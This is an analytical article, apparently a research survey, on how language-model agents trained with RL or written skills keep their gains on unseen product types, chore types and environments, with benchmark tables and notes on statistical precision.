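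*EvoMoSkill* (2026) provides one of the few comparisons of this kind for language-model agents. Its method improves an agent by rewriting a library of written instructions, without changing the model's parameters. When the instructions for a Qwen model were developed without any two-object chores, the agent succeeded on 102 of the 117 other test chores in ALFWorld (87%) but on only 9 of the 17 two-object ones (53%), a raw gap of 34 points. The comparison agent, which had practised two-object chores, succeeded on 12 of the 17 (71%), so about half of the gap was due to two-object chores being harder.

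The other half comes from three tasks, so it could easily be chance. EvoMoSkill repeats the comparison with two other models and with a second type of chore, examining an object under a lamp. Over all six comparisons, agents succeeded on 98 of 105 attempts when their training had included the type of chore and on 85 of 105 when it had not. Leaving out the type did not improve the result in any of the six. A loss of about 12 percentage points is a reasonable estimate for a new chore in a familiar household, at least for written instructions. Training that changes a model's parameters may give a different result.

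A comparison agent can also show that a gap in performance has a cause other than unfamiliarity. WILDS describes models trained to predict whether pedestrians stopped by New York police had a weapon. The models' accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, and training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not narrow the differences. WILDS suggests that the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

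### Why the number of categories limits precision

Suppose a tester wants to know an agent's average success rate over all the unseen categories it might meet, and tries m tasks in each of k categories. The variance of the resulting average is about

σ_B² ÷ k + σ_W² ÷ (k × m)

where σ_B² is the variance of the success rates between categories and σ_W² is the variance of the outcomes within a category. More tasks per category shrink only the second term.

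In this example, the tasks are pass-or-fail, the average success rate is 50%, and the standard deviation between categories is 0.2. The between-category variance σ_B² is therefore 0.04, and the within-category variance is 0.21. The tester can run at most 1,000 tasks.

- With 4 categories of 250 tasks, the variance is 0.04 ÷ 4 + 0.21 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0102, and the standard error is about 0.10.
- With 40 categories of 25 tasks, it is 0.04 ÷ 40 + 0.21 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0012, and the standard error is about 0.035.

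The 95% margin of error, about two standard errors, is 20 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second. With four categories, the standard error could not fall below 0.10 however many tasks were tested. A tester who treated the 1,000 tasks as independent would report a standard error of 0.016.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) instead includes 24 families of tasks, with one task in each. On the same assumptions, those 24 tasks would give a standard error of 0.10, the same as 1,000 tasks from four categories. However, one task, run once per condition, doesn't show whether the agent can handle the rest of the family.

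A between-category standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic for some environments. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) lists one agent's scores by type of task. Over the first eleven types in ScienceWorld, the scores range from 43 for growing fruit to 100 for finding an animal, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. Some of this spread is noise, because each type has only eight to ten test tasks. The spread was much smaller in ALFWorld, where the same agent scored 100% on five types and 82% on the sixth.

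Statisticians call groups of related observations clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for clusters, and recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. On one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the need for the correction depends on how researchers drew their sample or designed their experiment. The standard error should include variation between categories if the result is meant to apply beyond the four categories in the test, but not if the agent will only ever meet those four.

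The corrected formula still needs a fair amount of data. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), both ordinary and clustered error bars were too narrow when the test was small. The ordinary formula gives an error of zero when an agent passes every task, as the EvoMoSkill agent did on 18 lamp chores. The simple Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend puts that agent's true success rate between 82% and almost 100%.

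Miller shows that when two agents answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is lower if they tend to fail the same ones. The same should hold for whole categories, so testing the agent and its comparison agent on the same categories can give a usable estimate of C − U from fewer categories than either success rate would need on its own.

Even extreme results need to be checked on more categories. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model on 500 planning problems from two unseen domains. The model solved none of them, despite strong results in the domains it was trained on. The paper calls this strong evidence of a severe gap in its own setting, but draws no conclusion about fine-tuning in general because it covers only two unseen domains and one small model.

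The number of categories limits leaderboards too. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks. They measured how reliably a benchmark ranks models as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. They project a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over nine. Adding any number of tasks of the same kind to a single benchmark would raise its reliability by at most 0.10, because each benchmark had used only two or three harnesses and some models do better with one harness than another.

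### Twelve measures of reliability, and what they leave untested

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues, is the most detailed study of agent reliability so far. It defines twelve measures under four headings but does not withhold any task categories.

| Heading | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
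| Robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, with changed formats, and with reworded instructions, each divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how serious its violations are |

The overall score averages the first three headings. Safety stays separate, since a rare disaster would disappear in an average.

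The study tested models on two benchmarks, using 165 questions from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. It excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The study also tested each model with five rewordings of each instruction, with tools that had a 20% chance of failing, and with tools whose names and data formats had been changed.

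Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Failing tools and altered formats did little harm to most models, but rewording the instructions hurt some considerably. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their true success rate, but on GAIA it mostly became less useful for telling successes from failures.

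One of the twelve formulas in the February 2026 preprint, the measure of consistent outcomes, was wrong. It scored any task zero if the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The corrected formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on the task. It gives 0.36 for four successes out of five and 0.04 for three.

Princeton University's tracker, which uses the corrected formula and adds newer models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, shows the same pattern. Accuracy jumped again, but reliability improved only slightly on τ-bench, and on GAIA GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because robustness is already above 0.9 for most of the agents and can't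 rise much further. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the first agent and the last.

These results are weak evidence about unseen categories, because rewordings, tool failures and new formats are nearly all changes to the input rather than to the kind of task. Outsiders also don't know what the commercial models were trained on, so they can't sort the tasks into known and unseen. But on the tracker, the same agent can have quite different reliability scores on the two benchmarks, so reliability measured on one kind of work may not hold on another.

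Adding a thirteenth measure that divided accuracy on unseen categories by accuracy on known ones would not be enough either. The existing robustness measures compare altered tasks with the same tasks in their original form, so difficulty cancels out. A new category has no original version, so the ratio would also reflect any difference in difficulty between the categories. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to compare the agent with one that had practised the new category.

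## New product types and new task types in a familiar environment

A new product type should reduce an agent's performance less than a new type of task, because the agent can keep using the procedure it knows. Zhu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same methods in WebShop and ALFWorld, withholding some product categories from training in WebShop and some types of chore in ALFWorld. With ordinary GRPO, the agent retained about 94% of its improvement on unseen products but only about 41% on unseen chores.

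### The two splits

Zhu and colleagues used keywords to sort WebShop's 12,087 shopping instructions into seven product categories. The agent trained on 3,320 instructions from four categories (apparel, electronics, footwear and a catch-all called "other"). The test used 454 more instructions from those four and 207 from the three categories withheld from training (accessories, beauty and home decor). In ALFWorld, the three withheld chores were examining an object under a lamp, heating an object and placing two objects.

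| Category | Group | Untrained | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WebShop** | | | | |
| Apparel | Known | 4.4% | 35.1% | 30.7 |
| Electronics | Known | 4.6% | 22.6% | 18.0 |
| Footwear | Known | 3.4% | 39.0% | 35.6 |
| Other | Known | 1.0% | 49.5% | 48.5 |
| Accessories | Unseen | 2.5% | 27.7% | 25.2 |
| Beauty | Unseen | 3.7% | 47.3% | 43.6 |
| Home decor | Unseen | 5.5% | 25.9% | 20.4 |
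| Average | Known | 3.5% | 33.6% | 30.1 |
| Average | Unseen | 3.9% | 32.3% | 28.4 |
| **ALFWorld** | | | | |
| Place one object | Known | 28.6% | 80.0% | 51.4 |
| Cool and place | Known | 12.0% | 72.0% | 60.0 |
| Clean and place | Known | 18.5% | 88.9% | 70.4 |
| Examine under a lamp | Unseen | 38.5% | 76.9% | 38.4 |
| Heat and place | Unseen | 12.5% | 56.3% | 43.8 |
| Place two objects | Unseen | 12.5% | 16.7% | 4.2 |
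| Average | Known | 20.7% | 80.5% | 59.8 |
| Average | Unseen | 18.9% | 43.4% | 24.5 |

In WebShop, the agent's gain on unseen product types was 94% of its gain on known ones (28.4 against 30.1). In ALFWorld, the gain on unseen task types was only 41% of the gain on known ones (24.5 against 59.8). The WebShop agent improved more in all three unseen product categories than in electronics, even though it had trained on 938 electronics instructions. The type of product affected the gain more than whether the agent had trained on that type.

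### What carries over

An agent that has learned to buy sneakers can use the same procedure to buy curtains. Only the vocabulary is new, such as widths and fabrics instead of shoe sizes and sole types, and a language model has already learned those words from its original training on text.

The withheld chores change the sequence of actions to different degrees. Heating a potato differs from cooling one by a single step, in which the agent uses a microwave instead of a fridge. A lamp chore is short, but it ends when the agent switches on the lamp rather than when it puts the object down. A two-object chore changes the sequence most, because the agent can carry only one object at a time and has to go back for the second after placing the first. In all three types of chore the agent had practised, the first correct placement ended the task, which may be why it improved so little on two-object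 chores.

The WebShop split probably makes the retained gain look better than it would elsewhere, partly because of how the training instructions in the "other" category were chosen. Zhu and colleagues cut them from about 6,600 to 1,000, keeping ones that differed as much as possible from one another. The agent therefore practised on a wide range of goods, presumably including furniture, which is close to home decor.

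The second is that the agent still succeeded on only 33.6% of WebShop tasks after training, compared with 85.9% for the Skill-V method mentioned earlier. The untrained model almost never succeeded, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to operate the site, which helps equally with every product. Further improvement might depend more on knowledge of particular products, which might not carry over as well to new ones.

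### Small samples and unequal difficulty

The ALFWorld percentages imply a test of only about 53 unseen chores: 13 with a lamp, 16 with heating and 24 with two objects. Training raised the successes from 5 to 10 on lamp chores, from 2 to 9 on heating chores and from 3 to 4 on two-object chores. If each chore counts as an independent trial, the 95% range for the retained gain is roughly 11% to 71%. The WebShop test was larger, and its range is roughly 67% to 121%. The ranges barely overlap, and the two retained gains differ by about 2.6 standard errors, so luck in the choice of test tasks is unlikely to explain the difference. However, these ranges don't account for variation between training runs or between categories, and each split withheld only three categories.

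Difficulty is a more serious problem because neither split includes a comparison agent that practised the withheld categories. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, count the minimum number of sub-goals in each type of chore. Placing one object takes four: find it, pick it up, find the destination and put it down. A lamp chore takes three, and cleaning, heating or cooling takes five. Placing two objects, the type on which the agent failed, takes eight, the most of any type.

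If the two-object chores are excluded, the agent went from 7 to 19 successes on the 29 remaining unseen chores, and the retained gain rises from 41% to 69%. The fairest single comparison is between unseen heating chores and known cooling chores, because both take five sub-goals and the untrained model succeeded on about 12% of each. After training, the agent succeeded on 9 of 16 heating chores and 18 of 25 cooling chores. This gap of 16 percentage points could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 15 points.

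Length alone doesn't fully explain the failure on two-object chores either. EvolveR, another method that Zhu and colleagues tested on the same split, completed 12 of the 24 two-object chores, while GRPO completed four. But EvolveR completed only one of the 16 heating chores, fewer than the untrained model. The average score on unseen chores therefore depends heavily on which chores a tester withholds from training and how many of each the test contains.

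### The same contrast under ten methods

Zhu and colleagues ran ten RL-based methods on both splits. GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm, use RL alone. Four methods also store past experience in a memory and add relevant entries to the agent's prompt: MemRL, EvolveR, GRPO with the memory system Mem0, and GRPO with another memory system, SimpleMem. The other four, SkillRL, SKILL0, SLIM and the researchers' own Skill0.5, train the agent with written instructions called skills and give it instructions for the unseen tasks during testing.

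| Method | WebShop known | WebShop unseen | Retained gain | ALFWorld known | ALFWorld unseen | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.6% | 32.3% | 94% | 80.5% | 43.4% | 41% |
| RLOO | 31.1% | 32.9% | 105% | 85.1% | 41.5% | 35% |
| MemRL | 26.2% | 19.6% | 69% | 50.6% | 35.8% | 57% |
| EvolveR | 28.0% | 21.9% | 73% | 75.9% | 35.8% | 31% |
| Mem0 + GRPO | 29.5% | 23.0% | 73% | 48.3% | 17.0% | −7% |
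| SimpleMem + GRPO | 26.4% | 25.0% | 92% | 71.3% | 47.2% | 56% |
| SkillRL | 38.3% | 36.7% | 94% | 90.8% | 45.3% | 38% |
| SKILL0 | 35.2% | 35.4% | 99% | 85.1% | 39.6% | 32% |
| SLIM | 33.7% | 33.8% | 99% | 82.8% | 35.8% | 27% |
| Skill0.5 | 40.4% | 40.6% | 99% | 93.1% | 58.5% | 55% |

Every method retained more of its gain on new products than on new chores. The contrast is therefore less likely to be specific to GRPO, but the ten results are not independent evidence, because all the methods were tested on the same tasks. MemRL retained the largest share of its gain on ALFWorld, 57%, but that gain was small, and MemRL succeeded on fewer unseen chores than GRPO.

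On unseen products, the four memory methods lost between 1.4 and 6.6 points, while none of the other six lost more than 1.6. Mem0 with GRPO succeeded on only 10.2% of accessories, against 27.7% for GRPO alone, but it did better than GRPO on home decor. Zhu and colleagues say memory methods generally do worse because overly detailed memories clutter the prompt. That could also explain the losses on unseen products, because a record of buying boots contains many details that are useless for buying a necklace.

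Memory on its own did not consistently lower scores on unseen products. Five methods that gave the model notes or records of past attempts, but did not train it with RL, scored between 1.1 points lower and 2.4 points higher on unseen products than on known ones. However, they succeeded on less than 15% of tasks, so their scores had little room to fall. Agents trained with a memory may come to rely on it and then do worse when it contains nothing suitable.

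### Selling and reviewing unfamiliar products

Evidence from selling agents also suggests that performance drops little on new product types. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to negotiate with several simulated buyers at once. Each buyer has a secret maximum price for each product and can buy only one. The seller can send a limited number of messages, so it must decide whom to approach, what to offer and when to accept.

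In one run, a buyer offered $40 for a video recorder that had cost the seller $42.07. The trained agent declined, offered the same buyer two more expensive recorders, and accepted $140 for one that had cost it $55.99. The reward is the seller's profit divided by the profit it would make by selling everything at list price. Breaking a rule, such as selling below cost, ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

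The training products came from 12 Amazon categories, such as appliances, baby goods and pet supplies. The researchers withheld a thirteenth, musical instruments, which had a median list price of $165.49, compared with $44.10 for the others. The musical-instrument test also used five buyers, five products and twelve messages, up from three buyers, three products and seven messages in training, and a more varied set of buyer models. A comparison with the ordinary test would mix the effects of all these changes.

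Fortunately, the study also tested the agent on familiar categories in the same enlarged market, which is the right comparison.

| Test in the enlarged market | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, familiar products | −0.187 | 0.444 | 0.631 |
| Reward, musical instruments | −0.129 | 0.438 | 0.567 |
| Profit share without violations, familiar products | 0.240 | 0.493 | 0.253 |
| Profit share without violations, musical instruments | 0.253 | 0.483 | 0.230 |

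The retained gain in reward is 90%. It is below 100% mainly because the untrained model did better with instruments. The trained agent's reward differed by only 0.006 between the two tests, which is well within the margin of error. Part of the gain came from following the rules, since violations fell from about a third of negotiations to about 3% in both tests. But the retained gain in profit share is also about 91% in negotiations without violations, so the agent's bargaining carried over too.

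The simulation makes this kind of transfer easier than it might be in a real shop. In every category, it sets each buyer's maximum price by multiplying the list price by a random number between 0.40 and 1.15. The test covers new product descriptions, higher prices and a wider spread of prices, but not buyers who behave differently because they are buying instruments.

*SUMFORU* (Feng and Jiang, 2025) reports more mixed results for a simpler task. The model reads a description of a shopper and some product reviews, then writes a short summary and rates from 1 to 10 how well the product suits that shopper. It answers in a single step, so it is not an agent in the sense used here, but it is tested on new product types. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ten product categories, first with SFT and then with RL, and tested it on three others with 100 examples each.

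| Products | Average error, untrained | Average error, trained | Rank correlation, untrained | Rank correlation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known categories | 1.24 | 1.08 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Video games | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Arts and crafts | 1.36 | 1.16 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Industrial products | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Averaged over the three unseen categories, the error fell slightly more than on known products, but the rank correlation, which measures how well the model orders products, rose only about 72% as much. Feng and Jiang point out that the error for video games fell by only half the usual amount. But the untrained model was already most accurate on video games, and after training the errors in all three categories were close to the 1.08 for known products. The improvements therefore varied mostly because the categories had different errors before training.

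### Harder tasks of familiar kinds

The two-object chores were both unseen and long, which raises the question of how much performance drops when tasks get harder but stay the same kind. Xi and colleagues tested this in five environments. In each, they split the tasks into an easier and a harder half, based on how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them, and trained one agent on each half. The fifth environment, TextCraft, is a text game about crafting items, based on Minecraft.

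The last column takes the gain on harder tasks from training on easier ones and divides it by the gain from training on the harder tasks themselves. The usual retained gain would be misleading here. In WebShop, training on easier tasks raised the score on those tasks by 44 points and on harder ones by 60, because the easier tasks had less room for improvement.

| Environment | Score on harder tasks, untrained | Trained on easier tasks | Trained on harder tasks | Share of the gain |
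|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |

For a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, the shares ranged from 81% to 118%. Skills also carried over from harder tasks to easier ones. With the larger model, the agent trained on harder tasks was tested on easier tasks, and in every environment it beat the agent trained on easier tasks or came within 2.4 points of it.

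Much of what the agents learned seems to concern the environment as a whole. After training on easier BabyAI tasks, for example, the smaller model needed an average of 4.2 turns instead of 10.8. In ALFWorld, the larger model scored 89.7 on harder chores without having practised chores of the same difficulty. But Xi and colleagues sorted individual tasks by score rather than by type, so the agent may have practised easier examples of every type of chore. Their result suggests that greater difficulty reduces performance only slightly when the procedures are familiar, but it doesn't show that an agent can work out a procedure it has never practised.

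### Training on one type of chore

Kim and colleagues tested narrower training, also in ALFWorld and with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one experiment, the agent practised only two-object chores and then attempted all six types of chore. They repeated the experiment with harnesses that gave the agent different amounts of help. The minimal harness described each tool in one line. The rich harness explained when each tool works and what it is for. At every step, it also listed the tools available and the object the agent was carrying.

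With GRPO, the agent succeeded on 33.1% of all chores with the minimal harness and 50.6% with the rich one. With GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also assigns credit to individual steps, the difference was larger, at 28.8% and 73.4%. An agent trained on all six types with GiGPO and the rich harness reached 86.9%, which is 13.5 points higher than the agent trained on only one type.

The agent failed almost completely on some unseen chores, which the averages do not show. With GRPO, it completed 0.9% of heating chores using the minimal harness and 29.1% using the rich harness. With GiGPO, the same change raised success on cooling chores from zero to 51.4%. The agent had no practice with the tools for heating, cooling or cleaning because two-object chores never require them, and the descriptions in the rich harness supplied some of the missing knowledge.

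In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a Qwen model of the same size, also trained with GRPO, succeeded on 56.3% of heating chores. It had not practised heating, but it had practised cooling and cleaning, which have the same structure. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different harnesses and the 56.3% comes from only 16 chores. Still, it suggests that performance drops less on a new type of task when the training includes a similar type.

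Changing an agent's tools can also make a familiar task harder for it than a new one. Kim and colleagues trained agents on all six types of chore, then merged the 13 tools into five with new names, so that "Go" became one option of a tool called "ReceptacleControl". The chores stayed the same, and the prompt described the new tools. With GRPO and the minimal harness, success fell to 2.7%, below the untrained model's 13.5%. With GiGPO, it fell by 47.8 points under the minimal harness but by only 17.3 under the rich one. Under the minimal harness, 81.2% of the GiGPO agent's commands were invalid, and many called nonexistent tools with plausible names.

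The rich harness helped most when the agent had it during training. In ordinary tests, with the original tools and all six types of chore, the GRPO agent's success rate was 22.5 points lower when the harness was added only after training than when the agent trained with it. The harness also takes a lot of work to build. Its list of usable tools comes directly from the ALFWorld simulator, which tracks the full state of the household, and a company would need detailed knowledge of its own systems to produce an equivalent.

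## New environments and new kinds of work

Kim and colleagues changed the agent's tools but kept its chores the same. An agent that moves from household chores to an online shop faces a new goal, new tools, new rules and new pages all at once. Two studies from 2026 examined such moves by using RL to train a model in one environment and then testing it in others without further training. Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains in the other environments, while Liu and colleagues mostly found losses. In both studies, nearly all of the improvement was in the environment where the agent had trained.

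### Small gains with Qwen models

Xi and colleagues separately trained two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in each of five environments and tested every resulting agent in all five. In the table below, the "untrained" rows give scores out of 100. The other rows give the change from those scores in points, with the training environment in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
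|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 billion parameters** | | | | | | |
| Untrained | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |
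| **3 billion parameters** | | | | | | |
| Untrained | 15.3 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 61.8 | |
| WebShop | **+72.6** | +2.2 | +4.0 | +9.9 | +9.1 | +6.3 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 | **+18.1** | +8.3 | −1.1 | +3.9 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 | −1.5 | **+59.4** | −2.2 | +1.9 | −0.7 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 | −0.2 | +10.4 | **+78.6** | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 | −1.0 | +2.3 | −8.7 | **+24.7** | +1.4 |

Training raised scores by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training. In other environments, scores rose by an average of 3.4 points for the larger model and 3.3 for the smaller one. About 8% of the larger model's gain and 7% of the smaller model's therefore carried over, far below the 94% for new products and 41% for new chores.

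Many of the individual changes are too small to interpret. The TextCraft test, for example, has only 100 tasks, with eight attempts at each. The untrained score of 33.6 has a standard error of 1.7 points if the eight attempts at a task are independent, and 4.7 points if they always end the same way. The overall direction is clearer, since 28 of the 40 transfers were gains. But more than 60% of the larger model's total gain came from tests in BabyAI, where it already scored 67 before any training. Without the BabyAI tests, the model's average gain drops from 3.4 points to 1.7.

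The largest gain was in WebShop, where training in SearchQA raised the larger model's score from 28.6 to 47.1. A plausible explanation is that the model had practised writing queries and picking facts out of long results, both of which WebShop requires. In a run that Xi and colleagues describe, the untrained model entered the whole shopping request in the search bar, got many irrelevant results and chose a product from the wrong category. The agent trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product. Even so, the gain was less than a third of what training in WebShop itself would have added.

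The largest loss was also in WebShop, where training in BabyAI cut the larger model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues also trained some agents in two environments in sequence. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, and adding it after ALFWorld lowered the score from 34.3 to 25.7. They think the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies at each step. That can't be the whole explanation, because training in BabyAI raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

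BabyAI training also cut the smaller model's ALFWorld score by two thirds, from 13.2 to 4.5. SearchQA training, which helped the larger model so much in WebShop, lowered its ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8. The average of 3.4 points is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen when a particular agent moves to a particular environment.

### Mostly losses with a Llama model

Liu and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A drop in success rate can't be seen where a model almost never succeeds to begin with, so they prepared two starting models. The first was the Llama model after 20 steps of RL on WebShop. The second was trained with SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with a smaller number of runs that the first model produced in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the starting success rates and the changes in percentage points.

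| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After brief WebShop training** | | | | | |
| Starting model | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% | 3.1% | |
| ALFWorld | **+47.2** | −19.2 | +1.5 | – | −8.9 |
| WebShop | −15.0 | **+23.6** | +0.3 | – | −7.4 |
| Sokoban | −5.3 | −19.4 | **+36.0** | – | −12.4 |
| **After demonstrations** | | | | | |
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | |
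| ALFWorld | **+60.6** | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | −4.9 | **+28.7** | −5.1 | −4.2 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | **+35.7** | −5.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | **+20.2** | −2.2 |

Sixteen of the 18 transfers were losses, and the two gains were only 0.3 and 1.5 points. The retained gain was about −27% for the model with brief WebShop training and −12% for the one with demonstrations. Some agents lost more than half of their ability in the other environment. After training in ALFWorld, for example, success in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. (One table in the paper lists 10.8% for this transfer, but three others agree on 15.2%.)

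When Liu and colleagues continued two of the runs that had started from demonstrations, performance in other environments fell somewhat further. Doubling the length of the Sokoban training raised the gain there from 35.7 to 68.4 points, while the average loss elsewhere grew only from 3.7 to 4.7. In SciWorld, 60% more training doubled the gain to 41.8 points and raised the average loss from 2.2 to 4.0. These losses were still smaller than those from the original ALFWorld run.

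### Why the two studies disagree

Only WebShop and ALFWorld appear in both studies, so transfers between these two environments are the fairest comparison.

| Transfer | Qwen, 3 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, brief WebShop training | Llama, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld to WebShop | +6.6 | +5.7 | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| WebShop to ALFWorld | +9.9 | −2.4 | −15.0 | −4.9 |

The studies disagree even here, most of all about how ALFWorld training affects performance on WebShop. Part of the reason is that Llama had already been trained on WebShop, which is how it reached its starting score of 34.4%. After ALFWorld training, it made only 15.2% of purchases correctly, so it had lost much of what it had learned, but it still did better than the original Llama. Xi and colleagues started from the released Qwen models without any warm-up training, so those models had no recent WebShop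 training to forget.

Forgetting can't explain all the losses. Training on WebShop cut one model's success rate in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%, even though the model had not practised ALFWorld before in the study. Its success rate in Sokoban, which it had not practised either, stayed at about 13%.

The scoring also differs. Xi and colleagues give partial credit in WebShop and BabyAI, whereas Liu and colleagues count only complete successes. An agent that has learned elsewhere to finish its task before it runs out of turns can earn more partial credit without increasing its number of perfect purchases. The figures from Xi and colleagues fit this explanation. The average gain from training elsewhere was 7.2 points for the larger model and 5.5 for the smaller one in the two environments with partial credit, compared with 0.9 and 1.9 in the three with all-or-nothing scoring. The environments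 also differ in other ways, so the scoring may not be the cause.

The interface is a less likely cause of the losses with Llama. Liu and colleagues listed the allowed actions at every step in all four environments, so agents trained with the list also had it in new environments. But their example prompts show only the last one or two observations, while Xi and colleagues kept the whole history. Liu and colleagues also allowed 15 steps in WebShop and 50 in ALFWorld, while Xi and colleagues allowed 20 in every test.

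The two studies also used different models, one only Qwen and the other only Llama. Neither study varied the differences one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Xi and colleagues could easily check whether the gains on WebShop depend on partial credit by counting only complete successes in their existing runs.

The disagreement matters less to someone who wants to use an agent in a new environment, because the retained gain was close to zero in both studies, slightly above in one and slightly below in the other. Across all 58 transfers, the agent did between 19 points worse and 18 points better than the model it started from. The best forecast of an agent's success rate in a new environment is therefore roughly the starting model's rate there, with a wide margin on both sides.

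### Plans for unfamiliar domains

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, the study whose model solved none of 500 unfamiliar problems, provides some evidence on whether a model does better when given a complete description of a new environment. It uses PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A domain, such as running a ferry, lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. A problem adds a starting state and a goal. The model reads all of this and writes a plan, which is a sequence of actions. A checking program called VAL accepts the plan only if each action is possible when its turn comes and the plan reaches the goal.

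The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten domains, with 4,000 examples from each for training and validation. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid, ranging from 16% in the satellite domain to 100% in two others. The 500 unfamiliar problems came from two further domains, Rover and Briefcase.

The prompt contained the full rules of each domain, so missing information can't be the reason. The model had also learned to follow such rules to some extent. Its plans used the correct syntax and suitable objects, and relatively rarely included impossible actions. But they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

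A version trained with GRPO after an initial round of SFT reached 78.1% in the known domains but still scored 0% in the unseen ones. The researchers tried GRPO because SFT rewards a model for copying a reference plan even when other plans would work, which might have explained the failure in unseen domains. VAL supplied the GRPO reward, which was 1 for any valid plan that reached the goal, 0.1 for an executable plan that missed the goal, and −0.1 for a plan that attempted an impossible action. Two other versions, one with meaningless names for objects and actions and one with a more compact plan format, also scored 0% in the unseen domains.

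The paper gives no score for the untrained model on Rover and Briefcase, so the result does not show whether training helped or hurt in those domains. The researchers found that the untrained model earned too few rewards for RL to start from it directly, which suggests that it rarely produced a valid plan in any domain. If so, training left performance in the unseen domains unchanged, and the retained gain was zero.

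An earlier paper on fine-tuned planners, *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), reports the same failure. In unseen domains, its model often repeated irrelevant actions from its training domains. The model also had trouble with longer problems in Blocksworld, a training domain where the task is to stack blocks in a given order. Its share of valid plans there fell from 98.5% to 13.5%. By contrast, the agents that Xi and colleagues trained on easier tasks got most of the available gain on harder ones.

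Feedback may explain part of this contrast. Unlike agents, these planners write the whole plan before anything happens, so they never see results that could show they are going in circles. The planning results therefore probably underestimate how well agents would do, although the agents trained in a single environment did not retain much either.

### Frontier models in unfamiliar environments

All of these experiments used small models because researchers need to know exactly what goes into the training. The training data for the strongest commercial models are secret, so outsiders can only infer which environments and kinds of work those models were not trained on.

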